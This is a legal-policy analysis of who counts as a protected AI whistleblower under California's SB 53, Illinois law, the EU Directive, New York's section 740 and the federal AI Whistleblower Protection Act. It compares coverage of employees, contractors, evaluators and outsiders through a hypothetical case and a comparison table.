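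An objection from industry strengthens this case. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that researchers working on new technology often disagree about what is risky. They considered "specific and substantial danger" too subjective a standard and preferred to protect only reports of illegal conduct. A legislature that wants to protect warnings about lawful dangers could partly address this objection by protecting such warnings only when they come from people whose job is to judge danger.

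However, SB 53 selects people by employment status and job duties rather than by expertise. Red-teamers and auditors assess these risks professionally, but the September amendments removed them because of their contracts. To get informed reports, the legislature could have applied the "assessing, managing, or addressing" test to everyone who does such work, including non-employees. The test also excludes knowledgeable employees with other duties, such as a researcher who trained the model and understands it better than the safety team does.

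The reasonable-belief standard already filters out many uninformed reports. The accountant would have to show that she had reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic risk, and lunchtime gossip would rarely be enough. If she had seen the test results and an email from the safety team explaining them, she might meet the standard, but the definition would still exclude her.

### Trade secrets and unfair use

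Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode AI, a co-sponsor of SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. If a law protects too many people, he said, "the number of them that might take advantage of this in an unfair way" becomes very high. Encode wanted to protect the public, but it also took seriously the companies' wish to keep their trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers".

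The concern about secrets is reasonable. A short document describing a training method might be worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign government. Each person the law allows to take evidence out of the company adds to the risk of a leak, even if that person is honest and careful.

But SB 53 protects secrets mainly by controlling where reports go. It covers disclosures to officials and inside the company, exempts whistleblower reports from California's public records law, and requires officials to consider trade secrets before sharing a report. These safeguards would work just as well for contractors' reports. Protecting secrets is also an odd reason to cover only safety staff, since they often see some of the company's most sensitive information. And any employee can already give the attorney general confidential evidence that the developer has broken the law.

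Gandhi's point that covering more people would lead to more false claims is harder to dismiss. If one protected person in 500 would invent a safety concern to avoid being fired, a law covering 5,000 people would produce about ten false claims, while a law covering 250 safety staff would probably produce one or none. Each false claim costs the company legal fees and may make it hesitate to fire someone who deserves it.

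Limiting protection to safety staff also reduces honest reports. If safety staff are no more honest than their colleagues, the limit reduces true and false claims in roughly the same proportion. Gandhi's argument therefore works only if safety staff make better reports or a false claim does more harm than a true one does good. The second condition would be hard to defend for a law about catastrophes. Even if this part of SB 53 were narrowed, a dishonest employee could still allege that the company broke the law.

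### Who counts as "covered"

A narrow definition should at least be clear, so that employees know whether they are protected and companies know whom they must not punish. SB 53's definition is unclear. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but says a court may have to decide. The definition could be read broadly to include everyone with any responsibility for information security, or narrowly to include only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

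The broad reading depends on how the Labor Code defines a critical safety incident. The definition includes unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, if the access results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. A security engineer who guards the weights is plainly addressing the risk of theft, and stolen weights could count as lost property. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill's separate rules on incident reports as counting such access only when it causes death or injury. If a court preferred that version, the engineer's claim to be covered would be weaker.

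The uncertainty mostly affects the employee, who has to decide whether to report before a court rules on whether she is covered. Suppose an engineer spends one day a week reviewing safety tests. She may be responsible for "assessing" risk, or she may only be helping someone who is. If she wrongly assumes she is covered, she could lose her job and have no claim under this part of the law. A cautious engineer would keep quiet, so the definition may protect fewer people in practice than a court would eventually find it covers.

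Some contractors might qualify for protection, because California treats some people who are called contractors as employees. Under Labor Code section 2775, a person who works for pay is an employee unless the hiring company proves three things: that it does not control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent business doing that kind of work. A developer would find it hard to show that testing its own models is outside its usual business. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might be able to argue that they count as employees.

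This helps fewer people than it seems to. The code exempts many professional services and dealings between businesses from that test, and courts then apply an older one that gives more weight to who controls the work. An unpaid adviser doesn't qualify as an employee because she isn't paid, and an auditor is normally an employee of the audit firm, not the developer. A freelance red-teamer would have to prove in a lawsuit, after the retaliation, both that she was an employee and that she was responsible for assessing the relevant risks.

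### The companies SB 53 covers

The law's reach also depends on which companies count as developers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Covered employees at any frontier developer can sue over retaliation, but only large developers must provide the anonymous channel.

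In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. That count is out of date because xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and very probably now qualifies as large, since the revenue test includes affiliates. The Institute did not include Anthropic, but Anthropic's letter supporting the bill said the bill governs "frontier AI developers like Anthropic", and the San Francisco Public Press calls Anthropic one of the large firms subject to the law. Employees at a company that has not disclosed how much computing power it used may be unable to tell whether this part of SB 53 applies to them.

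Little is public yet about how people have used the law. The attorney general must publish the first annual summary of covered employees' reports, with names removed, by 1 January 2027. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must start recommending updates to SB 53's definitions of models and developers, but not to its definition of a covered employee. In November 2025 Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he had no plans to update the law.

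### Passing a bill

Supporters of the narrow definition can also argue that some protection is better than none. SB 1047 would have covered nearly everyone who worked on a frontier model, but it was vetoed. SB 53 became law, and it protects safety staff who report dangers when such reports had no protection in California before. Anthropic's letter listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's merits. Letters in the legislature's files, which the San Francisco Public Press obtained, show that opponents had strongly objected to the whistleblower provisions in early drafts.

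The votes support this argument less than one might expect. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025). The bill still covered contractors then, and consisted mainly of broad whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition to it in April. In September, after legislators had added the transparency rules and removed contractors from the protections, the Senate approved the final text by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

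The concession didn't win over the trade groups either. In their letter responding to the September amendments, they still opposed the bill unless legislators changed it further. They still objected to the whistleblower section's subject matter, not the number of people it covered. They called it an unnecessary rewrite of state law for one industry and argued that existing statutes already protected AI workers.

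The letter's examples don't support that claim. Labor Code section 6310 protects complaints about unsafe working conditions, so it would not help someone worried about a model's effect on the public. The letter also cites the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health or safety, but the act's main whistleblower provision covers fraud and securities violations.

None of this proves that a broader SB 53 would have become law. Newsom had to sign it, and he had already vetoed one bill from the same senator. Without a public record of the negotiations, outsiders cannot tell whether removing contractors was needed to secure his signature.

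### Illinois copies the definition

Illinois has since enacted a definition of a covered employee almost identical to the one in California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law. The whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

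The same words may have different effects in Illinois. Illinois counts unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a security engineer has a weaker argument for being covered there than in California. But a narrow definition leaves less of a gap in Illinois, because the state's general Whistleblower Act already protects private employees who report a substantial and specific danger. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* preserved the Whistleblower Act for employees the bill did not cover.

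The engrossed bill also required developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year. An employee who received a letter would have good evidence that the company considered her covered, while a posted notice would leave her unsure. The bill gave individuals no right to sue under the new act, so an employee who wanted compensation would have had to rely on other law.

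Illinois offers some support for the argument about what can pass a legislature. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that SB 315 passed with broad bipartisan support and the approval of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But the law also requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. California had dropped its own audit requirement in September 2025 to satisfy opponents, ten months before the two companies accepted one in Illinois. Companies may therefore be willing to accept more than California's legislators assumed, possibly including protection for contractors. It remains untested whether they would accept that in Illinois, where the law's definition of who is protected leaves out the independent auditors.

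## The case for protecting everyone with work-based access

A work-based definition would cover the auditors whom Illinois leaves out. It would protect anyone who learned of a danger through work, or through access that the developer agreed to give, regardless of job title, qualifications or pay. This would include a freelance tester who finds a flaw while attacking a model under contract, and an unpaid academic who studies an unreleased model with the developer's permission. It would not include someone who finds the same flaw through an ordinary user account.

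The main example is the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive. Its preamble states that people who learn of wrongdoing through their work need protection from retaliation because, unlike ordinary complainants and bystanders, they depend economically on an organisation that can punish them for reporting it. It adds that people in a working relationship, paid or unpaid, have access to information that the public lacks.

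On this view, access to information and the risk of retaliation matter more than expertise. A cleaner who finds a suppressed test report on a desk and the engineer who wrote it have both seen something the public cannot see, and both can lose their jobs for passing it on. The cleaner still needs reasonable grounds to believe that what she reports is true.

### Article 4 of the EU Directive

Article 4 of the Directive applies to people who "acquired information on breaches in a work-related context". Member states must include workers and civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, members of management and supervisory boards, volunteers, paid and unpaid trainees, and anyone working under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. The article also covers former staff, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment.

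The article also protects some people who have reported nothing. It covers "facilitators", who help a whistleblower in confidence in a work-related context, such as a colleague who explains how to file the report. It also covers colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, and companies and other organisations that the whistleblower owns, works for or is connected with through work.

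For AI, the most useful feature of Article 4 is that it doesn't require people to work for the organisation they report. Suppose a non-profit in Berlin tests a developer's model under an unpaid agreement, and one of its researchers sees the developer hide a bad result. She qualifies because she is a worker who learned of a breach at work, and the clause on connected organisations also protects the non-profit. The Directive's examples of forbidden retaliation include cancelling a contract for goods or services early and blacklisting someone across an industry. They don't include withdrawing free access to a model, but the ban covers retaliation of any form.

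The Directive protects reports about breaches in listed areas of EU law, which did not originally include AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the Directive to reports of infringements of that act. Before then, to be protected, someone reporting an AI developer had to show that the facts concerned an area already on the list, such as product safety or data protection.

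European law therefore restricts what people may report more than it restricts who may report. It does not cover dangers that break no rule, although the Directive does cover conduct that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. This gap is smaller than it would be in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that ignored an alarming test result and released the model anyway would probably be breaking that duty.

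The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for reports in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports and lets the sender exchange messages with officials afterwards. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel devoted to AI. Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, who have written on the American proposals, advised the Office on it. People who used the channel in its first eight months had no protection under the AI Act.

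The Directive now gives people who report to an EU body such as the AI Office the same protection as people who report to a national regulator. This mostly helps people who work in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but if her employer fires her for it, she will normally have to bring a claim under American law.

### New York's section 740

New York comes closest to the European approach among the states with frontier AI laws. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, regulates frontier developers but has no whistleblower section. Workers there instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry.

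Since January 2022, section 740 has defined an employee to include former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors for an employer's business and have no employees themselves. It protects them if they reasonably believe that the employer's conduct breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can seek a jury trial, reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the employer acted maliciously or wilfully, punitive damages.

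Under New York's law, which doesn't mention AI, a product engineer or freelance red-teamer can therefore report a lawful but dangerous release without having to estimate whether it could kill more than 50 people. SB 53 lets only safety staff report lawful but dangerous releases.

Section 740 still only forbids employers to punish their own employees for reporting the employer's activities. A researcher at an outside evaluator works for the evaluator, so a report about the developer isn't covered. An unpaid adviser isn't protected because the definition of an employee requires some form of pay. A red-teamer who hires an assistant becomes an employer and loses protection, which seems odd, since hiring an assistant doesn't change what the red-teamer saw.

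### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would give AI workers in every state similar protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers reports of AI-related violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, and a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

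The bill protects "covered individuals", including current and former employees and independent contractors. Coverage does not depend on a person's safety duties or on how much computing power the company uses, so the bill would protect an accountant at a small start-up as well as a safety researcher at OpenAI.

The definition of "employer" sets the tighter limit. It covers a person or organisation that "pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work. A tester who earned $50 for an afternoon of attacking a model could bring a claim against the company that paid her, but a volunteer who did the same work could not, because the company would not count as her employer.

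This definition protects outside evaluators from their own employers but not from the developers whose models they test. Suppose a researcher at a testing organisation tells a member of Congress that a developer misreported her results. Her organisation could not lawfully fire her for this, because it pays her and the bill does not require a report to be about the reporter's own employer. The developer does not pay her, so it could lawfully bar her from testing its next model. Gitau and colleagues describe such researchers as falling outside the protected class, which is correct with respect to the developer, though the bill would still help them against an employer worried about the consequences of a report.

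The bill protects an internal report only if it goes to a supervisor, or to someone else at the person's own employer who has the authority to act. A data labeller employed by a labour vendor is therefore not protected if she alerts the developer's safety team, even though that team is best placed to fix the fault. The bill would protect her if she wrote to a regulator or to Congress instead.

A person who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary did not decide within 180 days, and the complainant's bad faith had not caused the delay, the complainant could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A complainant who won would be reinstated with the same seniority and receive double back pay with interest, compensation that includes legal and expert fees, and any other remedy the Secretary or court thought appropriate. No contract could waive these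 rights or force the person into arbitration first. The burden-of-proof rules come from an aviation safety statute and match those Ganz and Koch recommend.

### The July 2026 amendments

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, support S. 1792 but want Congress to strengthen it. Their proposals, by Gitau and colleagues, include changes meant to protect the staff of evaluation and auditing organisations.

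They would replace "covered individual" with "covered person". In American statutes "person" normally includes companies and associations, so an evaluator could bring a claim in its own name. This matters because a developer can retaliate against one researcher by cutting off her whole organisation.

The new term would include anyone an employer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or to safety-relevant information about one. People would no longer need to be paid to qualify. The clause would cover an academic with early access to a model, and an auditor who reads confidential test reports but never uses the system.

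They would also widen "employer" to include any entity that can influence a covered person's work for the developer through a written contract, whether or not money changes hands. The bill forbids retaliation only by employers, so the first two changes would achieve little without this one. It would allow the testing organisation's researcher to bring a claim against the developer.

Finally, a covered person could go straight to a federal district court if a complaint to the Secretary of Labor was not appropriate. The Labor Department's procedure is meant for disputes between workers and the businesses that pay them, so it would not suit a non-profit complaining about lost access to a model.

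These changes leave a gap in the bill's ban on retaliation. S. 1792 forbids discrimination "in the terms and conditions of employment" or of a contractor's work. The most likely punishment for an unpaid evaluator is losing access, and a developer could argue that free access to a model is not a term or condition of either. The amendments do not change that wording, but a sentence naming loss of access as a form of retaliation would close the gap. The remedies also need attention, because double back pay would not help someone who was never paid. The clause allowing any other appropriate remedy might let a court order the developer to restore access, but evaluators would be safer if Congress made that explicit.

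Gitau and colleagues also want to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill, so that it would protect a report of a substantial and specific danger whatever the company had done about it. They object that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition, that nobody knows what an appropriate response is, and that an employer could cite any cosmetic measure as its response. The condition is hardest on contractors and evaluators. An employee can at least ask around, but a red-teamer may be able to prove that a model gives usable instructions for an attack and still have no idea what the company did after she filed her findings.

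The remaining proposals would apply to everyone the bill covers:

- Reports of violations of state AI law would count, along with reports to state regulators and attorneys general.
- People who lawfully help a whistleblower would have protection, much like the Directive's facilitators, and so would people who refuse an order that they reasonably believe to be illegal.
- A court would presume retaliation if the employer acted within 90 days of the report, unless the employer proved otherwise.
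- Back pay would expressly include equity.
- A whistleblower whose visa was at risk could receive permission to work and to stay for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending.
- Companies could not use contracts to discourage reports, and officials could ask a court to halt retaliation before the case ended.
- An organisation that retaliated could pay a civil penalty of up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and a manager who did so knowingly and intentionally could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five in aggravated cases.

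Retaliating against someone who disclosed a substantial and specific danger would count as aggravated. Protecting such disclosures is one of the bill's main purposes, so the five-year maximum would apply to a large share of cases. With the wider meaning of "employer", a manager at a developer could face prison for dropping an outside partner. Legislators who are willing to protect evaluators may well balk at that penalty, and the case for a wider definition does not depend on it.

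The two organisations are less sure about protecting people who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect disclosure to the press or the public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. In their best-practice guide from the same month, Ganz and Koch note that other countries allow this, but they decline to recommend it because it has no precedent in the United States.

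The guide would also protect board members, job applicants, people whom an employer wrongly suspects of being whistleblowers, and close relatives and co-workers if punishing them would deter a report. It also covers third parties that provide services for assessing, managing or addressing critical risk, and their staff. California uses similar wording to define which employees it covers, but Ganz and Koch use it to include outsiders.

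### How well the precedents fit

Gitau and colleagues argue that Congress has already accepted the principle behind their amendments. They rely mainly on section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code, which came from a defense bill for 2013. It protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees who report wrongdoing such as waste, violations of law connected with a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In 2016, Congress added people working under personal services contracts. The law protects all these people because of the work they do, although none of them are federal employees.

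The comparison shows that a whistleblower need not be on the payroll of the organisation at the top of the chain, but it is weaker on retaliation. Section 4712 mainly stops a contractor from punishing its own staff, whereas a researcher at an evaluator is more worried about retaliation by the client. The equivalent in government contracting would be a department telling a contractor to get rid of someone. Current law makes an exception to the ban on retaliation when a federal official issues a binding directive within their authority.

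A pending bill would close that exception, and it is a better model for AI than the statute it amends. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) would deny executive branch officials the authority to request a reprisal and let the head of the agency propose discipline for any official who requested one. It would protect contractors and grantees themselves, their current employees, people working under personal services contracts, and former employees who reported before they left. An AI law could likewise protect the evaluator as an organisation and forbid the developer to ask for anyone's removal.

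The contractors bill has wide support. The Senate passed its version without objection on 21 May 2026, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). A Democrat and a Republican sponsored a companion bill in the House, and govinfo's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* records a motion to pass it under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

It could also help some AI workers directly. The House text lists a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as a separate subject of protected reports, without tying it to a particular contract. Read literally, that would protect staff at any AI developer that sells to the federal government, and at its subcontractors on that work, when they report a dangerous model to an eligible official. A court might read it more narrowly, since the rest of the section is about contracts and grants.

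The False Claims Act is a mixed precedent. Gitau and colleagues take the word "person" from it, and the act lets any person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. But its separate retaliation clause protects only an "employee, contractor, or agent". Congress accepted information from anyone but protected only people in a working relationship, which is roughly where a work-based definition draws the line. The act supports the proposed court action more firmly, because it lets someone who suffers retaliation sue in federal court without going to an agency first.

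The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is the best argument for spelling out in advance who is covered. Its whistleblower section protected employees of publicly traded companies, and the Labor Department read that to exclude employees of those companies' private subsidiaries. In 2010 Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the section, complained that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them on this ground. Congress added subsidiaries that year, and in 2014 the Supreme Court extended the section to contractors' employees in *Lawson v. FMR*. Neither change helped people who had reported fraud in the first years. Grassley is now the lead sponsor of S. 1792, whose definition of an employer leaves room for a similar dispute about who works for whom.

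### Federal proposals in December 2026

S. 1792 has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. S. 1792 already covers contractors, though they credit the amendment with adding that protection. A near-copy of the bill would leave the same gap in protection for outside evaluators.

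Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much larger proposal the same month. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) repeats S. 1792's definitions of "covered individual" and "employer" almost word for word and offers the same remedies. On its face, the section protects fewer kinds of report. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes it as covering violations of federal AI law. The text also refers to disclosures that federal employees may make under civil service law, which include reports of substantial and specific dangers. That reference might protect a private worker who reports a danger that breaks no law. But the draft does not explain how rules written for civil servants would apply to a private company, so a worker who relied on them could not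 be sure of protection.

The draft would require large developers to hire licensed auditors and give them access to unredacted material. If a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have seven days to refer it to the Attorney General. Yet the auditor's staff would have no claim under section 113 against the developer they reported, because the developer does not employ them. The draft has the same omission as Illinois, even though it depends more heavily on auditors.

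The draft would also suspend for three years any state law that specifically regulates AI model development. New York's section 740 should remain in force because it applies to every industry. California's special protection for safety staff might be suspended, which would replace a state law that has a clear rule on dangers that break no law with a federal law that lacks one. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the draft.

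In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a shorter successor, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the bill's nine sections, none of which is about whistleblowers. A LessWrong post, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, calls this omission odd because the bill creates a confidential channel for reporting incidents that any "member of the public" may use. The channel would be as open as the UN Declaration, but the bill would not protect the people who used it.

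*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three further proposals under consideration by 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican. It compares them on licensing, testing, liability and the power to block dangerous models, and doesn't mention whistleblowers. Neither does *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Summaries often omit minor provisions, so these omissions are only weak evidence about the bills, but they suggest that whistleblower protection is not among the features the sponsors most want to advertise.

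How much protection outside evaluators would need depends partly on who employs them. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If they were federal employees, existing law would protect most of them when they reported a substantial and specific danger, and a developer could not end their careers by ending a contract. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organisations to evaluate developers, and the staff of those organisations would be in the position that AIWI and CARMA describe.

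Private auditors are about to become more common whatever Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Any bill that has not become law by the time the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### People with no agreement

Supporters of an open definition object that a work-based one leaves unaffiliated researchers unprotected. The EU Directive's preamble assumes that bystanders have nothing to fear from the organisation they report, but this is often untrue in AI, where a developer can ban them or threaten to sue.

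A defender of the work-based definition can answer that an outside researcher needs a different law, a safe harbor. That answer is reasonable if a legislature passes one, but none of the definitions in S. 1792, section 113 or section 740 would help her in the meantime.

The AIWI and CARMA wording also excludes some people who have the developer's permission. For example, a professor might get access to an unreleased model after a phone call with a friend at the company. The professor would have permission but no written agreement. Requiring a written agreement gives courts something to check and lets companies know whom they have brought under the law, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their arrangements informal. The Directive protects people without this requirement, and an American bill could accept other proof of permission, such as a login issued by the developer.

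Companies might object that the same wording covers too many people. Developers often give customers early versions of a product under terms accepted online, so thousands of customers may arguably have access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Congress could limit the clause to access given for testing, auditing or research. But that would exclude most customers, including a hospital or power company that learns through ordinary use how an unreleased model behaves when something goes wrong.

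### The developer as gatekeeper

A developer chooses its evaluators, writes their agreements and decides when those agreements end. Under a work-based definition, it would also choose whom the law protects, much as a developer in California does when it assigns safety duties. It could favour evaluators who rarely complain, or show evaluators only the version of a model it is about to release.

Developers are less able to limit who is protected under a work-based law than under a role-based one. Under California's role-based definition, a company can let a product engineer see every alarming result and still leave her outside the special protection because her job description doesn't mention risk. Under a work-based law, it could leave her unprotected only by keeping her away from the information, and a company that did this widely would struggle to build or test its models.

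The harder problem is that unpaid evaluators depend on access that developers give voluntarily, and a developer may sign fewer agreements if each one creates another possible plaintiff. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. If it were large, there would be fewer evaluators for the law to protect, and the public might learn less about dangerous models than it does now.

Mandatory audits would limit the damage because a developer would still have to hire an auditor, though it could replace one that had reported it. Under the amended S. 1792, the old auditor could argue that its report contributed to the decision, and the developer would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have switched anyway. An evaluator working under a voluntary agreement could make the same argument if the developer ended its access early. If the agreement expired, the evaluator would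 have to prove that the developer would have renewed it if not for the report, even though the developer had never promised to do so.

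## Whom each definition leaves out

Suppose a large frontier developer finds in testing that its new model can help a novice make a pathogen. It releases the model anyway, with a public safety report that makes the result sound harmless. Eight people learn that the report understates the danger. A member of the safety team ran the test, and an engineer in another department saw the figures. A former employee helped design the test before she left. A freelance red-teamer, whom the developer pays directly, got the dangerous answers out of the model, and a data worker at a labour vendor graded them. A researcher at a non-profit tested the model under a written agreement, for no fee. An academic got similar answers from the released product through an ordinary account. A member of the public received the internal test results in an email from a stranger.

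Each of them tells a government authority, and the developer finds out and retaliates. To isolate the question of who qualifies, this section assumes that each person reasonably believes what they report, uses a channel the law accepts, and works where the law applies. It also assumes that the law covers the subject, so under SB 53, for instance, the safety report would count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

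In the table, "yes" means the law protects the person against the developer. "Own employer" means the law stops only the person's own employer, if they have one, from punishing them. The columns for S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, follow the narrower of two possible readings of "employer".

| Person | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | S. 1792 as introduced | S. 1792 with AIWI and CARMA's changes | EU Directive | Open definition |
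|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-team employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Former employee | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract red-teamer | Only if a court treats her as an employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data worker at a vendor | Own employer | Own employer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpaid outside evaluator | Own employer | Own employer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
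| Academic using the public product | Own employer | Own employer | Own employer | Arguable | Yes |
| Member of the public with a leaked file | Own employer | Own employer | Own employer | No | Yes |

### Engineers, former staff and freelancers

The engineer qualifies for protection under SB 53 only because the developer misled the public, and she may not know that when she decides whether to report.

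It is unclear whether California protects former employees, because neither of its sections specifies whether "employee" includes someone who has left. An employee who reported while she worked at a developer and lost her job for it has an ordinary claim. If she instead reported a year after leaving, and the developer then warned other companies against hiring her, she would have to persuade a court that she still counted as an "employee". S. 1792 and the Directive explicitly cover former staff.

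The red-teamer's protection under S. 1792 depends on who pays her. If the developer hired her through a staffing agency that paid her, she would be in the same position as the data worker, even though she ran the same tests on the same model.

### The vendor's employee

The hardest question in the table is whether S. 1792, the U.S. Senate bill, protects the data worker against the developer or only against the vendor. The bill defines an employer as whoever pays a covered individual for work. The vendor pays the data worker, so it is her employer. The developer pays the vendor rather than the worker, so it is unclear whether the developer is also her employer.

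On the narrow reading, the developer may retaliate against her because she was not on its payroll. The remedies support this reading, since reinstatement and back pay make sense only against a company that had her on its payroll. The definition would also achieve very little if it included every company that pays somebody.

Her lawyer could answer that the bill forbids any "employer", not only her own, to discriminate, "directly or indirectly", against "a covered individual" in the terms of that person's employment. The developer is an employer because it pays its own engineers, and the data worker is a covered individual because she is an employee. If the developer gets the vendor to remove her, it has indirectly changed the terms of her employment. Elsewhere in the same section, the drafters wrote "the employer of the covered individual" when they meant a particular one, so the broader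 wording here may be deliberate.

The argument is reasonable, but she would be unwise to rely on it. Accepting it would also make the developer liable for persuading a bakery to fire the member of the public, and a court might doubt that Congress intended such broad liability without saying so. The Supreme Court read similar words broadly in *Lawson v. FMR*, but the workers in that case were suing their own employers.

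A claim against the vendor that employs a contract worker would sometimes be enough to protect her. If the developer complains about her report and the vendor then fires her, the report contributed to the dismissal, and the vendor cannot easily excuse itself by blaming its client. But the developer may ask for someone else on the project without giving a reason, and a vendor that has never heard of the report cannot have punished her for it. Or the developer may move the whole contract to another supplier, in which case she and her colleagues lose their jobs and the vendor loses business. In both of these situations the developer retaliated against her, but she cannot clearly sue it.

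The wider definition of "employer" proposed by Gitau and colleagues would help her. They had evaluators in mind, but a developer's contract with a labour vendor normally gives the developer the kind of influence over her work that their wording requires. Their other main change, from "covered individual" to "covered person", would not help her, because she already qualifies as an employee.

The EU Directive explicitly covers people who, like her, work under the direction of a supplier. Its ban on retaliation is not limited to employers, so she could bring a claim against either company under the national law that implements the Directive.

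In California, a vendor's employee can bring a retaliation claim against the vendor, because section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who tell a government agency about a violation of law, even if their own employer didn't commit it. But the Labor Code governs only employment contracts under California law, according to the Institute for Law & AI, so it wouldn't protect an annotator in Nairobi. S. 1792 probably wouldn't either, since the administrative judges who heard early claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act consistently rejected those from people who worked abroad.

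### The evaluator, the academic and the stranger

SB 53 leaves outside evaluators especially exposed to retaliation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they have no protection even for taking part in a government investigation. The non-profit's researcher could still use section 1102.5 if the non-profit retaliated against her, but she has more to fear from the developer.

In Europe, the Directive protects the academic only if she learned of the breach in a "work-related context", which means that she got the information through her work and could face retaliation in that work. She meets the first condition if studying AI models is part of her job. She may meet the second if the developer closes an account that she needs for her research or complains to her university. Someone who found the same flaw through the same kind of account, but at home as a hobby, would meet neither condition.

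She also knows less than the other seven. She can show that the product does something the safety report suggested it wouldn't, but she can't tell whether the developer knew.

AIWI and CARMA's amendments do not help her against the developer, because she used a public product and their new category requires access to a non-public system or to safety-relevant information about one. The member of the public has non-public information, but the category does not cover him either, because the developer did not give him that information under a written agreement.

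In the American columns, the academic and the member of the public both have some protection against their own employers. S. 1792 covers any employee, whether or not they work in AI. If the member of the public worked in a bakery and forwarded the file to a senator, the bakery could not lawfully fire him for it. This protection might matter to the academic if the developer put pressure on her university. It would be of little use to the bakery worker, since the developer is far more likely to threaten him with a lawsuit than to put pressure on the bakery.

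An open definition would protect his report to the authorities, but a statute would need a separate rule on whether he could keep or publish the file.

### Who notices wrongdoing

Leaving people out matters more if they are the ones who tend to notice things. Most of the evidence comes from fraud.

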